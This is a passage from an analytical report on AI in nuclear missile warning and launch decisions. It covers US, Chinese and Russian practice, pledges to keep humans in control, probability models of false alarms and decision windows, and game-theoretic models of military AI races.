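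**Assessment of intent.** If the missile is real, somebody has to judge whether it is a test, a strike on a third country or the start of a nuclear war. Agahi thinks AI may lack the political and military context for this. The shortage of data from real nuclear crises also matters most at this step. Bidders for DIU's project can offer synthetic data instead, which is generated by simulation. It works well for physics, such as the path of a warhead through the atmosphere, but is much less useful for intent, because the programmer has to guess how a frightened enemy leader would behave and the model is trained on that guess.

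A language model trained on a lot of history might still identify something useful, such as a scheduled exercise that explains the launch. I expect AI to be more valuable for finding innocent explanations, which staff can then check, than for estimating the probability of an enemy's intentions.

**Briefing and orders.** General Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, said in 2024 that his staff might need a couple of hours to work out how to carry out a course of action requested by a president, and that he would like to come back with options in "a couple of minutes". That would give the president more time to compare options in a slow crisis. A missile attack would not allow a couple of hours, so options produced quickly might be the only new ones the president gets.

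This failure is hard to spot because every option the model lists could be accurate. Leaving out "wait for radar" would still be a serious mistake. AI Frontiers points out that leaders under stress tend to settle on the first ideas they hear, and that in the Cuban Missile Crisis some of the most dangerous proposals came early and were dropped later. If software gives leaders their first list of options within two minutes, the order and wording of that list may determine what they decide.

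Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command wants AI to help after the decision too, by finding the fastest and most secure path for an order from the president to the crews. He argued that no human operator could tell which of a hundred paths an enemy had compromised. He also said that a human must stay in the loop to make sure the data are right, since with corrupted data "we have no way of actually determining" whether the output is sound. These two statements are hard to reconcile, because an operator who cannot tell which path is compromised can do little to check the software's choice.

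### China and Russia

Outsiders know less about the Chinese and Russian systems, especially about AI in them. China has infrared warning satellites and large radars, and President Putin said in 2019 that Russia was helping it build a warning system. The Pentagon's 2025 report on China's armed forces says that the satellites can reportedly detect a missile about 90 seconds after launch and that an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. That is close to Blair's timeline for the United States.

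Chinese writers call their version of launch on warning an "early warning counterstrike". It is in tension with China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first, because a country that fires on warning relies on its sensors before any explosion has confirmed an attack. If the alarm were false, its intended retaliation would be the first use.

AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which involved AI for nuclear decisions. This is decent evidence against a Chinese plan to automate launch, but weaker evidence against Chinese work on AI for missile warning, because software that identifies missiles may not count as making nuclear decisions and the most sensitive projects may never appear in a published request. Richter and Tom found Chinese analysts who expect AI to improve warning.

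Russia also has warning satellites and a ring of large radars. Its nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, lists reliable information about a ballistic missile launch against Russia among the conditions for using nuclear weapons. The doctrine therefore permits launch on warning without requiring it. Russia has not made public what counts as "reliable" or what role software plays in deciding it.

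### How much of a priority is nuclear AI?

Scharre and Depp, two American defence analysts, wrote in June 2026 that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. The publicly known programmes fit that description fairly well. They consist of one filter that may or may not be in service, one call for bids, and several ideas.

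Isabelle Williams is more worried in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026). She argues that AI is already entering the nuclear enterprise through intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support, while governments have a limited understanding of the risks. She does not name a nuclear programme that has moved too fast, and her examples of AI in use come from conventional wars in Ukraine and Iran.

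Most of this disagreement is about what counts as nuclear AI. Suppose the Pentagon buys a program for ordinary intelligence work, to summarise reports on Russian bomber movements. The program belongs on Scharre and Depp's list of things that have priority over nuclear AI, but it also belongs on Williams's list if an analyst sends a summary to STRATCOM during a crisis. Both lists can be right, in which case the low priority of nuclear AI is not very reassuring, because tools could reach nuclear staff without anyone having tested them for nuclear use.

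AI Frontiers gives a reason to expect little demand for nuclear AI that seems right for targeting but does not apply to missile warning. Conventional forces need help finding targets hidden in large, changing surroundings, but nuclear planners mostly have large targets that they chose in advance. Warning staff already search thousands of false tracks for a handful of real missiles.

On the evidence so far, Scharre and Depp describe dedicated nuclear programmes more accurately than Williams does, but she is right to look for problems in general-purpose tools. Her case would be much stronger with even one documented example of such a tool contributing to a nuclear assessment.

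### Promises of human control

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reports that China had until then resisted saying so in public. A month earlier, Biden had issued a memorandum that prohibited using AI to get around existing launch procedures. Trump's Memorandum 11 has since replaced it. A US statute is harder to replace than a memorandum, and section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025 calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions.

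Scharre and Depp call the Lima statement, which did not include Russia, a valuable first step. AI Frontiers gives it less weight, suggesting that it came easily because neither leader would ever have handed the decision to a machine. The statement is still useful to have on record because, without it, each side might suspect the other of building an automatic launch system and feel pressure to build one too.

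Trump and Xi returned to the subject twice in 2026. At their September summit in Washington, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI "under human control" while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes official statements in which the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The summit produced nothing specific about launch decisions.

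Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who described their agreement on television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". These are quite different promises, because "any" would include a missile defence battery firing at an incoming drone, while "major" might exclude everything short of a bombing campaign. Neither government has explained how the agreement will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

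Even on its broadest reading, the United States' promise that a human will make the launch decision would not protect a president from a bad warning. A filter could pass a false track, fusion software could give it a confidence of 98%, and a language model could write a briefing with three ways to strike back. If the president read it, thought for five minutes and ordered a launch, the United States would have kept its promise, because a human made the decision. Williams makes the broader point that it is unclear what meaningful human control is when leaders rely on AI assessments, or when AI has sped up events so much that leaders need it to keep up.

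Governments could also make a pledge about warning, for instance that a person will look at the unfused data from each sensor before anyone tells a leader that an attack is under way. Outsiders would find this almost impossible to verify, because satellites can count missile silos but not the steps in a software pipeline. Each country would still have its own reasons to keep the pledge.

### Reviews and rules for incidents

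A country can conduct a fail-safe review without an adversary's agreement. Williams defines such a review as a comprehensive, independent and periodic examination meant to make nuclear systems as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The United States held one in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in 2021. Williams wants all countries with nuclear weapons to conduct new reviews that account for AI, because older ones were based on assumptions made without it in mind. These were that systems behave largely as designed, that testing can establish whether they work, and that human judgement remains central.

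Such a review could trace every AI output that reaches a nuclear commander, including output from tools bought for other purposes. That would do much to settle Williams's disagreement with Scharre and Depp, although much of the answer would be secret. But if commanders replace their language models within 30 days of each new release, a review every few years will describe software no longer in use. The review would therefore have to examine how a force approves changes as well as the version in use when the reviewers visit.

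The other proposal concerns encounters between armed forces. In 2021 Michael Horowitz, who later ran the Pentagon office for autonomous weapons policy, and Paul Scharre suggested an international agreement on incidents with autonomous systems. They modelled it on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed after years of dangerous manoeuvres and some collisions between their ships. That agreement bars crews from simulating attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at the other side's vessels, sets signals for ships operating close together, and has officers from the two navies meet every year to review what went wrong. It does not limit the number of ships either side may have, which helped make it acceptable.

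An agreement for autonomous systems might set rules for how an uncrewed boat behaves near a foreign warship and give its owner a quick way to report a malfunction. A captain who sees an uncrewed boat heading straight for the ship cannot tell whether someone ordered it to do so. However, a government could blame software for a deliberate provocation, and neither side would let the other inspect its code. Annual meetings help a little, because the excuse becomes less convincing each time a government repeats it.

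These rules would apply where forces meet, in the air or at sea. Missile-warning software runs in a country's own command centres, so such an agreement would not cover its errors unless the parties added them. The US-Chinese incident channel could cover them if both governments count a false warning from an AI system as an "AI incident". An official in Washington would then have to reach the right person in Beijing, ask whether the missiles were real, and believe the answer, all within the few minutes the president has to decide.

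## Probability models of false alarms and short decision time

An AI system that combines satellite and radar data could make each sensor more accurate and still produce more false alarms that both sensors appear to confirm. Simple probability theory shows how this could happen, and when faster software makes up for having less time to decide.

### How much to believe an alarm

Bayes' rule is the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence. For a missile alarm it is:

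chance that the alarm is real = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the prior, the chance of an attack before anyone sees the alarm; d is the share of real attacks the sensor detects; and f is how often it raises an alarm when there is no attack.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, that the sensor detects 99% of attacks, and that it raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the other days. Over 100 million days, there would be 1,000 attacks. The sensor would detect 990 of them and raise about 100,000 false alarms. Only about 1% of its alarms would therefore be real, although the sensor is right on 99.9% of days.

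The mathematical case for dual phenomenology is that, with a second independent sensor of equal quality, an alarm on both is much more likely to be real than an alarm on one. Independence means that a false alarm on one sensor makes a false alarm on the other no more likely. Both would then raise a false alarm on the same day only once in a million days. In the same 100 million days, they would jointly detect 980 attacks and raise 100 joint false alarms, so a double alarm has a 91% chance of being real.

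Now suppose that both readings pass through one AI system, and that a fault in it can make both sensors appear to see missiles. Each sensor's false-alarm rate stays at 0.1%, but some of those false alarms are now shared:

| Share of each sensor's false alarms that is common to both | Chance that a double alarm is real |
|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| 1% | 47% |
| 10% | 9% |
| All | 1% |

Better accuracy may not compensate for this. If the AI system also cut each sensor's false alarms by 80%, but a tenth of the rest were shared, a double alarm would have a 33% chance of being real. False double alarms would come 20 times as often as with the older, independent sensors. To match those sensors, the AI system would have to keep the shared portion below about one in 200. Each sensor would raise a false alarm only once in about 14 years, so testers would have to measure that portion by deliberately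 feeding faults into the system.

In her master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, Marsh (1985) made a similar calculation with real alarm counts. She used a rate of one dangerous false alarm a year. If the United States launched on a warning from only one type of sensor, a president might have to decide about once a year whether to launch on a false alarm. If it waited for warnings from both satellites and radar, a second false alarm would have to begin within 27 minutes of the first, which would happen about once in 19,467 years. Marsh concluded that the United States would probably never launch by accident under the stricter rule.

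Her result depends on false alarms in the two types of sensor being independent. If one dangerous alarm in 100 affected both types, the expected wait would fall from 19,467 years to about 100. Independent checks also mattered in the alarms in her data. When staff at the command centre called the sensor sites, the sites had no sign of a launch on their displays. That check would have been much weaker if those displays had shown output from the same software.

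### The unknown prior

Nobody knows the true prior probability of an attack. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a study of warning systems with imperfect sensors, makes the general point that probabilities estimated from so little evidence may be "fuzzy". With a prior of 1 in 10 million instead of 1 in 100,000, two independent alarms would give only a 9% chance of a real attack. Forecasters could in theory supply a better estimate, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) discusses using forecasts to estimate the overall risk of nuclear conflict. But even decades without an attack would probably not show which of the two priors was more accurate.

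A crisis also raises the prior probability of an attack. If it rises to 1 in 100, a single alarm has a 91% chance of being real, so the crisis has the same effect as confirmation from a second sensor. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which assesses missile warnings, once used a similar rule. According to an account by Blair, quoted in *Appendix and Supplement to “Analyzing and Reducing the Risks …”* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013), NORAD gave infrared satellites, radar and strategic intelligence equal weight, and any two were enough for high confidence. In the illustrative case, this would be reasonable only if the intelligence made an attack a thousand times likelier. Political tension can last for weeks, and it does not confirm that missiles are in the air now.

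AI could influence the prior as well as the sensor readings. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, describes growing interest in AI for strategic warning, partly because commercial systems reportedly predicted events before the invasion of Ukraine (SCSP, 2025). If one model wrote the intelligence estimate and also interpreted the satellite data, a single error in the model could be counted as two independent pieces of evidence.

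### Running out of time

Even a false alarm that staff would eventually recognise is dangerous if they recognise it too late. A simple formula gives the number of alarms each year that are still unresolved when the decision window closes:

unresolved alarms a year = r × exp(−W/m)

Dangerous false alarms arrive at a rate of r a year, staff take m minutes on average to resolve one, and W is the decision window in minutes. Staff keep checking the alarm while the leader deliberates. These numbers are again illustrative:

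| Case | r | m | W | Unresolved a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 2 | 10 | 0.07 |
| Window halves | 10 | 2 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Window and resolution time both halve | 10 | 1 | 5 | 0.07 |
| Window halves, alarms fall by 80% | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0.16 |

Halving the decision window increases the frequency of unresolved alarms from one in 15 years to one in 15 months. If AI also halves the time needed to resolve an alarm, the risk returns to its original level. Removing 80% of the alarms only partly offsets the shorter window, because the rate of unresolved alarms is proportional to the number of alarms but depends exponentially on the length of the window.

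The formula assumes that alarms arrive independently and at a constant rate, that the window is the same for each, and that staff work equally well under pressure. The constant rate is doubtful because false alarms are more common early in the life of a new warning system (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2016). A force that kept replacing its AI models might never leave that early period.

The exponential distribution is an even bigger assumption. It implies that an alarm that has been unresolved for five minutes is as likely to be resolved in the next minute as a new one. In practice, the alarms left after five minutes are probably the hard ones. Suppose that nine of the ten alarms take one minute on average and the tenth takes an average of 11 minutes. The overall mean is still two minutes, but about 0.4 alarms a year stay unresolved after ten minutes, instead of 0.07.

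AI may well be best at resolving easy alarms. If it resolved the nine easy alarms instantly, the mean resolution time would fall from 2 minutes to 1.1. With a five-minute window, the simple formula would then predict 0.11 unresolved alarms a year, but the true figure would be 0.63, hardly better than the 0.70 without AI. A supplier who reported only the average time saved would, perhaps unknowingly, hide the hard alarms that matter.

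### The Cold War model

In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) modelled the steps from a strategic alarm to a launch. They found that leaders in a crisis would have almost no time to tell a false alarm from a real one unless those leaders adopted launch on warning. They estimated that, under launch on warning, there was a roughly 50% chance that a lengthy crisis would include a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack.

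In the interview *Untrustworthy PALS* (Banner, 1986), Wallace estimated that extremely serious false alarms occurred about once a year and pointed out that the Cuban Missile Crisis had changed alert levels for 30 days. One such alarm a year gives only an 8% chance in 30 days, so the 50% estimate must also depend on less serious alarms. NORAD held 255 conferences on possible threats in 1983, or about 21 in 30 days. If one in 30 of those alarms stayed unresolved for too long, the chance of at least one in a 30-day crisis would be about 50%.

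Marsh had already objected to an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey, who counted every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm and assumed automatic retaliation if one took too long to resolve. She thought they had overlooked the people in the process. She attributed the rising number of conferences to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling them.

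Wallace answered the point about people by telling Banner that leaders might have less than a minute to decide, and that in that time a human "performs no better than a computer". If he was right, a human in the loop adds little safety when time is that short. But a president can decline to decide within the minute, and a model with automatic retaliation does not include that option.

### Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's model

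The 50% figure applies only if there is a crisis. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimated the yearly chance that the United States or Russia would launch missiles because it wrongly believed the other had attacked.

One probability model of accidental nuclear war uses a fault tree, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In calm times, a false alarm leads to a launch only if it appears on a second sensor system, reaches the US president or the Russian leader, and that leader decides to launch. In a crisis, an alarm from one sensor system may be enough if staff cannot resolve it in time. The tree also includes nuclear terrorism that looks like a missile attack, but this adds little to the total probability.

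The model used ranges for most inputs because their exact values were uncertain, and it was run 10,000 times with values drawn from those ranges. The number of lower-level alarms ranged from 43 to 255 a year, based on NORAD's figures for 1977 to 1983. The yearly chance of a US-Russian crisis ranged from zero to 6%, with 2% most likely, and a crisis lasted 13 to 30 days. The mean time to resolve an alarm was between one and six minutes.

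Barrett and colleagues estimated the chance of inadvertent nuclear war at an average of 2% a year, with a median of 0.9%. The middle 90% of results ran from 0.02% to 7%. When they assumed that leaders would never launch on a false alarm in calm times, the average fell to 1% and the median to 0.3%, with a range from 0.001% to 5%. Results that vary this widely are not much use as a forecast, and Barrett and colleagues advise readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to specific values.

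The probability that a leader would launch in response to a false alarm is the model's weakest input. For a crisis, the model treats every probability between zero and 100% as equally likely, which gives an average of 50%. For calm times, the average is one in three, based on the only suitable case identified, the Norwegian rocket incident of 1995, in which Russia's leader did not launch. If a leader in calm times would launch on only one in 100 such alarms, that part of the estimated risk would fall by a factor of more than 30.

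The absence of an inadvertent nuclear war is weak evidence that the risk is low. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without one rule out, with 95% confidence, only a yearly risk above 8%. Near misses are also ambiguous, because they may show that the safeguards work or that luck has not yet run out. A paper from the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan calling this the "catch 22 of close calls". The cryptographer Martin Hellman estimated the risk of nuclear war from all causes at about 1% a year. This does not independently support Barrett and colleagues' estimate, because they took their crisis probability from his work.

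The model is more useful for comparing changes. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. If each country instead kept its forces off alert half the time, the risk would fall to 0.5%.

The submarine result also suggests where AI could help. The table below applies the exponential formula to Barrett and colleagues' most likely decision times in a crisis. It compares their most likely resolution time, 3.5 minutes, with the 1.75 minutes of a hypothetical AI system that halves it.

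| Apparent attack | Window in minutes | Unresolved without AI | Unresolved with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles, against the United States | 20.25 | 0.3% | 0.001% |
| Land-based missiles, against Russia | 16 | 1% | 0.01% |
| Submarine missiles, against the United States | 3.25 | 40% | 16% |
| Submarine missiles, against Russia | About 0 | About 100% | About 100% |

Resolving alarms faster helps most where leaders already have time. It does not help a Russian leader who believes a submarine has fired from nearby, but moving the submarines would help a great deal. The 20 minutes for the United States is also much longer than the seven in Blair's timeline. With seven minutes, 14% of alarms would stay unresolved without AI and 2% with it.

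### Crises and human doubt

Several of the model's inputs change in a crisis. Barrett and colleagues assume, for example, that both countries then act on one type of sensor instead of two. For the United States, this lengthens the most likely decision window for land-based missiles from about 15 minutes to 20, because leaders no longer wait for confirmation. In the first illustrative case, unless the crisis itself had made an attack much more likely, a warning from one type of sensor would mean a 1% chance that the attack is real, compared with 91% if a second type confirmed it.

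Operators can also mistake a breakdown for an attack. The appendix by Barrett and colleagues quotes Blair's finding that NORAD was worried enough about sabotage to treat an unexplained sensor outage during a nuclear crisis as a positive sign of attack. Under such a rule, a crash in a shared AI system could both raise an alarm and remove the means of checking it. A model that assumes alarms occur independently at a fixed rate would not capture this possibility.

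The equations also omit human doubt. In the best-known example, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did not believe a satellite report of five American missiles in 1983. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) describes the siren and the red screen flashing "launch", and points out that such alerts can worsen automation bias. A model could include doubt by multiplying the number of unresolved alarms by the chance that a leader acts on one. AI might raise or lower that chance. If it halved the number of unresolved alarms but made leaders twice as likely to act on those that remained, the risk of a mistaken launch would stay the same.

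Marsh observes that if the system predicts impact in ten minutes and the officials are still conferring after fifteen, there was probably no launch. Waiting therefore gives a leader evidence that no improvement in software could have supplied earlier. The simple formula ignores what happens after the decision window closes, when it is too late to launch before impact but still possible to recognise a false alarm.

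### What reactor safety could add

No published model appears to estimate how AI in missile warning would change the yearly chance of nuclear war, and the shortage of data from real nuclear crises makes one hard to build. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) comes closest in method, but it models the detection of secret weapons programmes. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) discusses how AI could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks.

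Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose borrowing probabilistic risk assessment from nuclear power. Reactor engineers use fault trees, along with event trees that start from one failure and follow how each safeguard responds. American regulators began to quantify accident risks this way in 1975, and by 1986 they had set a benchmark of less than a one-in-a-million chance of a large radioactive release per reactor per year. Saltini and Pan suggest limiting the probability of an accidental nuclear launch to, for example, one in 10 million a year, whatever technology a country uses.

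In their example, an AI system fabricates threat data. A redundant system may correct the error, or operators may catch it by checking the source data. Suppose such an error occurs once a year, the redundant system and the operators each miss one in 100 errors, and a leader acts on one in 100 of the false reports that get through. The risk of a mistaken launch is then one in a million a year, ten times the suggested limit. If the operators rely on the same AI output as the redundant system, they might miss half of the errors that it misses, which would raise the risk to one in 20,000 a year.

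A country could not prove from experience that it had met the limit, since that would take about 30 million years without an accident. It would instead have to combine estimates for each part of the system. Engineers know how often a reactor pump fails because many similar pumps have run for years, but a newly released AI model has no such record. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that the method deals poorly with human and organisational failures, and that countries may be unable to quantify the risks of AI with confidence.

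A fault tree can help even before anyone has reliable numbers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) explains that engineers use it to find minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that cause the accident. If satellite and radar data are processed separately, a false alarm from both requires two failures. If one AI system processes both, its failure alone may be enough. The diagram shows designers that staff need a way to check each sensor without relying on that system.

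## Theories of military competition and organisational failure

A force may field new warning software despite knowing that it can corrupt two sensors at once, because its leaders expect a rival to field something similar first. Theories of competition are meant to explain that choice, while theories of organisations cover what happens afterwards, when people have to run the system every day for years.

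### A game with two states

Suppose two hostile states each choose between testing a new system fully and fielding it fast. If only one fields fast, it gains a military advantage of 3 and its rival loses 3. If both do, the advantages cancel out. Each state that fields fast also causes accidents, with an expected loss of 2 for each side, because a false alarm on one side endangers the other too. The numbers are invented, and the table shows one state's result.

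| | Rival tests | Rival fields fast |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 0 | −5 |
| Field fast | 1 | −4 |

Each state does better by 1 if it fields fast, whatever its rival does. Both therefore field fast and end at −4, although both would have had 0 if they had tested. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise without either state being stupid or misinformed.

If under-tested systems are so unreliable that the advantage, and the rival's loss, shrink to 1.5, testing is better by 0.5 whatever the rival does. Against a rival that tests, a state gets −0.5 by fielding fast and 0 by testing. Against a rival that fields fast, it gets −4 by fielding fast and −3.5 by testing. In this game, a state fields fast whenever the advantage is larger than the harm from accidents that it bears itself, regardless of the harm to its rival.

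People who fear a military AI race and people who doubt there is one can agree that states are rivals, that accidents happen and that leaders are rational. They disagree about whether an unreliable system's benefits to its owner outweigh the harm from its accidents. The answer surely differs between uses. A cheap drone that misses a third of its targets may still be worth having, but a warning system that saves two minutes and occasionally reports an attack that isn't happening is probably not.

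Leaders act on the advantage they expect, which may differ from the advantage they get. If the true advantage is 1.5 but a supplier has convinced both governments that it is 3, both will field fast and end at −4.

States also play this game repeatedly. Suppose each state would respond to a rival's fast fielding by fielding fast itself from then on. The state that does so first gains 1 in every round until the rival notices, and gets −4 in every round after that. If the rival notices after one round, the first state loses more than it gains. If the rival takes ten rounds to notice, the first state gains 10 before its losses begin, which may tempt leaders who care mostly about the next few years.

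In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model competition between two AI firms, and they think the model might also apply to the United States and China. A disaster would end both firms' profits, and it becomes more likely as the leading firm's technology moves further ahead of a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate. When the risk is low, the firms race. At intermediate risk, racing and restraint are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. When the risk is high, the firms do not race forever. A moderately dangerous technology could therefore lead to a worse outcome than a very dangerous one, because the firms may not fear it enough to stop racing.

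They also found that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while before deploying them. Armed forces hide far more than firms do, so they would probably find restraint even harder to sustain.

### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) presented the best-known model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice*. They assumed that the first true AI would be extremely powerful, so finishing first would matter a great deal.

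Each of n teams has a capability x, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest x − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, capability affects who wins more than reducing safety does.

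Each team picks the safety level that is best for it given what the others do. The winner's safety level then depends on what the teams know:

- If no team knows any capability, including its own, safety is μ/(en).
- If each team knows only its own capability, safety is x/(en − e + 1).
- If every team knows all the capabilities, the leader's safety is its lead over the second team divided by e.

Safety cannot exceed 1 in any of these cases. For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

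| What the teams know | e = 1, μ = 2 | e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 50% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

In both columns, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about any team's capability, including their own. A team that does not know whether it is ahead cannot tell whether cutting corners would win it the race or only add risk to a race it would have won anyway. Which of the other two rows is safer depends on the circumstances. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and a weak team wins only if its rivals are weak too. When they know every team's capability, a strong leader with a strong rival just behind it also cuts corners.

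Armed forces may sometimes make an AI race safer by revealing their capabilities instead of keeping them secret. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, applied the model to states and added luck, so that the state with the higher score usually, but not always, wins. In their main example, knowing the rival's capability is more dangerous than not knowing it only if small leads are decisive enough that a lead of 0.1 gives more than a 65% chance of winning. When luck matters more than that, openness makes the race safer, mostly because states that discover a wide gap compete less hard.

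Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build missiles. It had 40 by 1961, when it learned that the Soviet Union had four. The episode shows that a mistaken fear of being behind can speed up a programme, but not that anybody skipped a safety test. Emery-Xu and colleagues have only one historical case for each combination of secrecy and gap, so the cases do not test their theory.

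The basic model fits military AI badly in one respect, because the race does not end when one country deploys first. If one country fields AI for missile warning, its rival will still field its own, and either system can raise a false alarm. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a version of the model in which the loser's carelessness also adds to the risk. This makes the race more dangerous, because each state bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the resulting safety.

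Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested whether real people behave this way in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, in which 338 people played a race in pairs. Players could move forward one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. An unsafe move also earned the player more immediately, but raised that player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that cautious people would take fewer risks, but neither prediction held.

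A further search of the data showed that players were substantially more likely to make an unsafe move just after their opponent had made one. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, although that result was statistically significant only in some versions of the analysis. The finding about opponents supports the idea that haste on one side encourages haste on the other, but it came from an exploratory search. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas a general who fields a bad system also endangers people who had no say in the decision.

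### Why "arms race" is a poor description

Political scientists usually reserve the term "arms race" for rivals who expand their forces unusually fast in response to each other. Paul Scharre argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military AI did not qualify because it made up too small a share of defence budgets. He still warned that competition could make military AI less safe, since forces could cut trials short and each side might speed up its operations because the other had done so.

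Horowitz (2018), a former Pentagon official, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that AI is "much more akin to the internal combustion engine or electricity than a weapon". A treaty that capped AI would therefore have no obvious unit to cap.

An observer can track a classic arms race by counting weapons. If Scharre is right, it is more useful with military AI to track how long trials last and whether they get shorter after a rival fields something new. The American cuts to test oversight may be a sign of this kind of competition, but a foreign rival is only one possible cause.

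Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, thought that winning the military competition would not remove the risk of accidents either. In *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, he argued that a lead in technology may deter attacks, but that deterrence "discourages malevolence, not inadvertence". Rivals soon copy new technologies, and Danzig expected many of these rivals to have lower safety standards and less money for safety than the United States. An American lead would therefore tend to increase the number of accidents that could harm Americans.

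He also thought that keeping humans in the loop was of "little and declining benefit". He recommended planning for accidents as seriously as for attacks, designing systems that recover well, and helping opponents control their own accidents. In the game, this help benefits both states. If both field fast, and one helps the other reduce the harm its accidents cause from 2 to 1, both end at −3 instead of −4.

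That help could backfire, though. In the version where unreliable systems bring an advantage of only 1.5, both states test. If one state helped the other halve the accident harm from its fast system, fast fielding would be worth 0.5 to the state receiving help, so it would stop testing. The helper's payoff would fall from 0 to −2.5. Danzig's advice therefore works best for technologies that a rival is going to field anyway.

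### The fear of being struck first

In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, the American economist Thomas Schelling (1960) argued that an accident starts a war only if somebody reacts to it: "Accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." He had little historical evidence and drew partly on novels, including one in which a rogue American general tries to force his country into a nuclear war.

Schelling thought the danger came from the advantage of striking first. A leader who sees a doubtful alarm can wait if an hour's head start makes no difference, but if it makes a great difference, the leader has to consider whether the alarm is real, whether the other side has also seen something alarming, and whether it expects an attack and will strike to forestall it. The initial fears can grow through what *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) calls a "multiplier" effect.

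In a simplified model, each side initially sees a 10% chance that the other will attack, and each percentage point on one side's estimate adds half a point to the other's. Both estimates settle at 20%. If each point adds 0.8 of a point instead, they settle at 50%, although neither government has become more hostile. Faster weapons and shorter decision windows could plausibly increase this effect because they leave governments less time to reassure each other.

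A country can keep a surprise attack from destroying its missiles either by detecting the attack early enough to launch them or by putting them where they will survive. Schelling preferred the second method. Leaders who rely on warning must choose, each time an alarm sounds, between launching their missiles and risking their loss, while leaders with missiles on submarines can wait. An enemy who knows they can wait also has less reason to panic. AI for missile warning is an investment in the first method. It may still be worth having, but money spent on it cannot be spent on harder silos or safer communications.

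Schelling also distinguished systems prone to accidents from systems prone to accidental war. Keeping bombers in the air might cause more crashes than keeping them on the ground. But those bombers would survive a surprise attack, so leaders would be under less pressure to react to an ambiguous warning. The reverse can happen with AI. Software that tracked enemy submarines perfectly could still terrify the country that owned them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

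States do not always want the lowest possible risk of an accident. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) described brinkmanship as deliberately creating a risk of war that neither side fully controls. The opponent backs down because it fears that events might get out of hand. A government that uses this tactic might therefore see some advantage in weapons that the other side thinks are not fully under its control. Schelling's argument is theoretical, and he did not estimate how often leaders would think this way.

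### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however good their staff are. These systems are complex and tightly coupled, so small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw. A university is also complex, but its staff usually have time to correct a mistake. A missile-warning network connected to forces that are ready to fire is both complex and tightly coupled.

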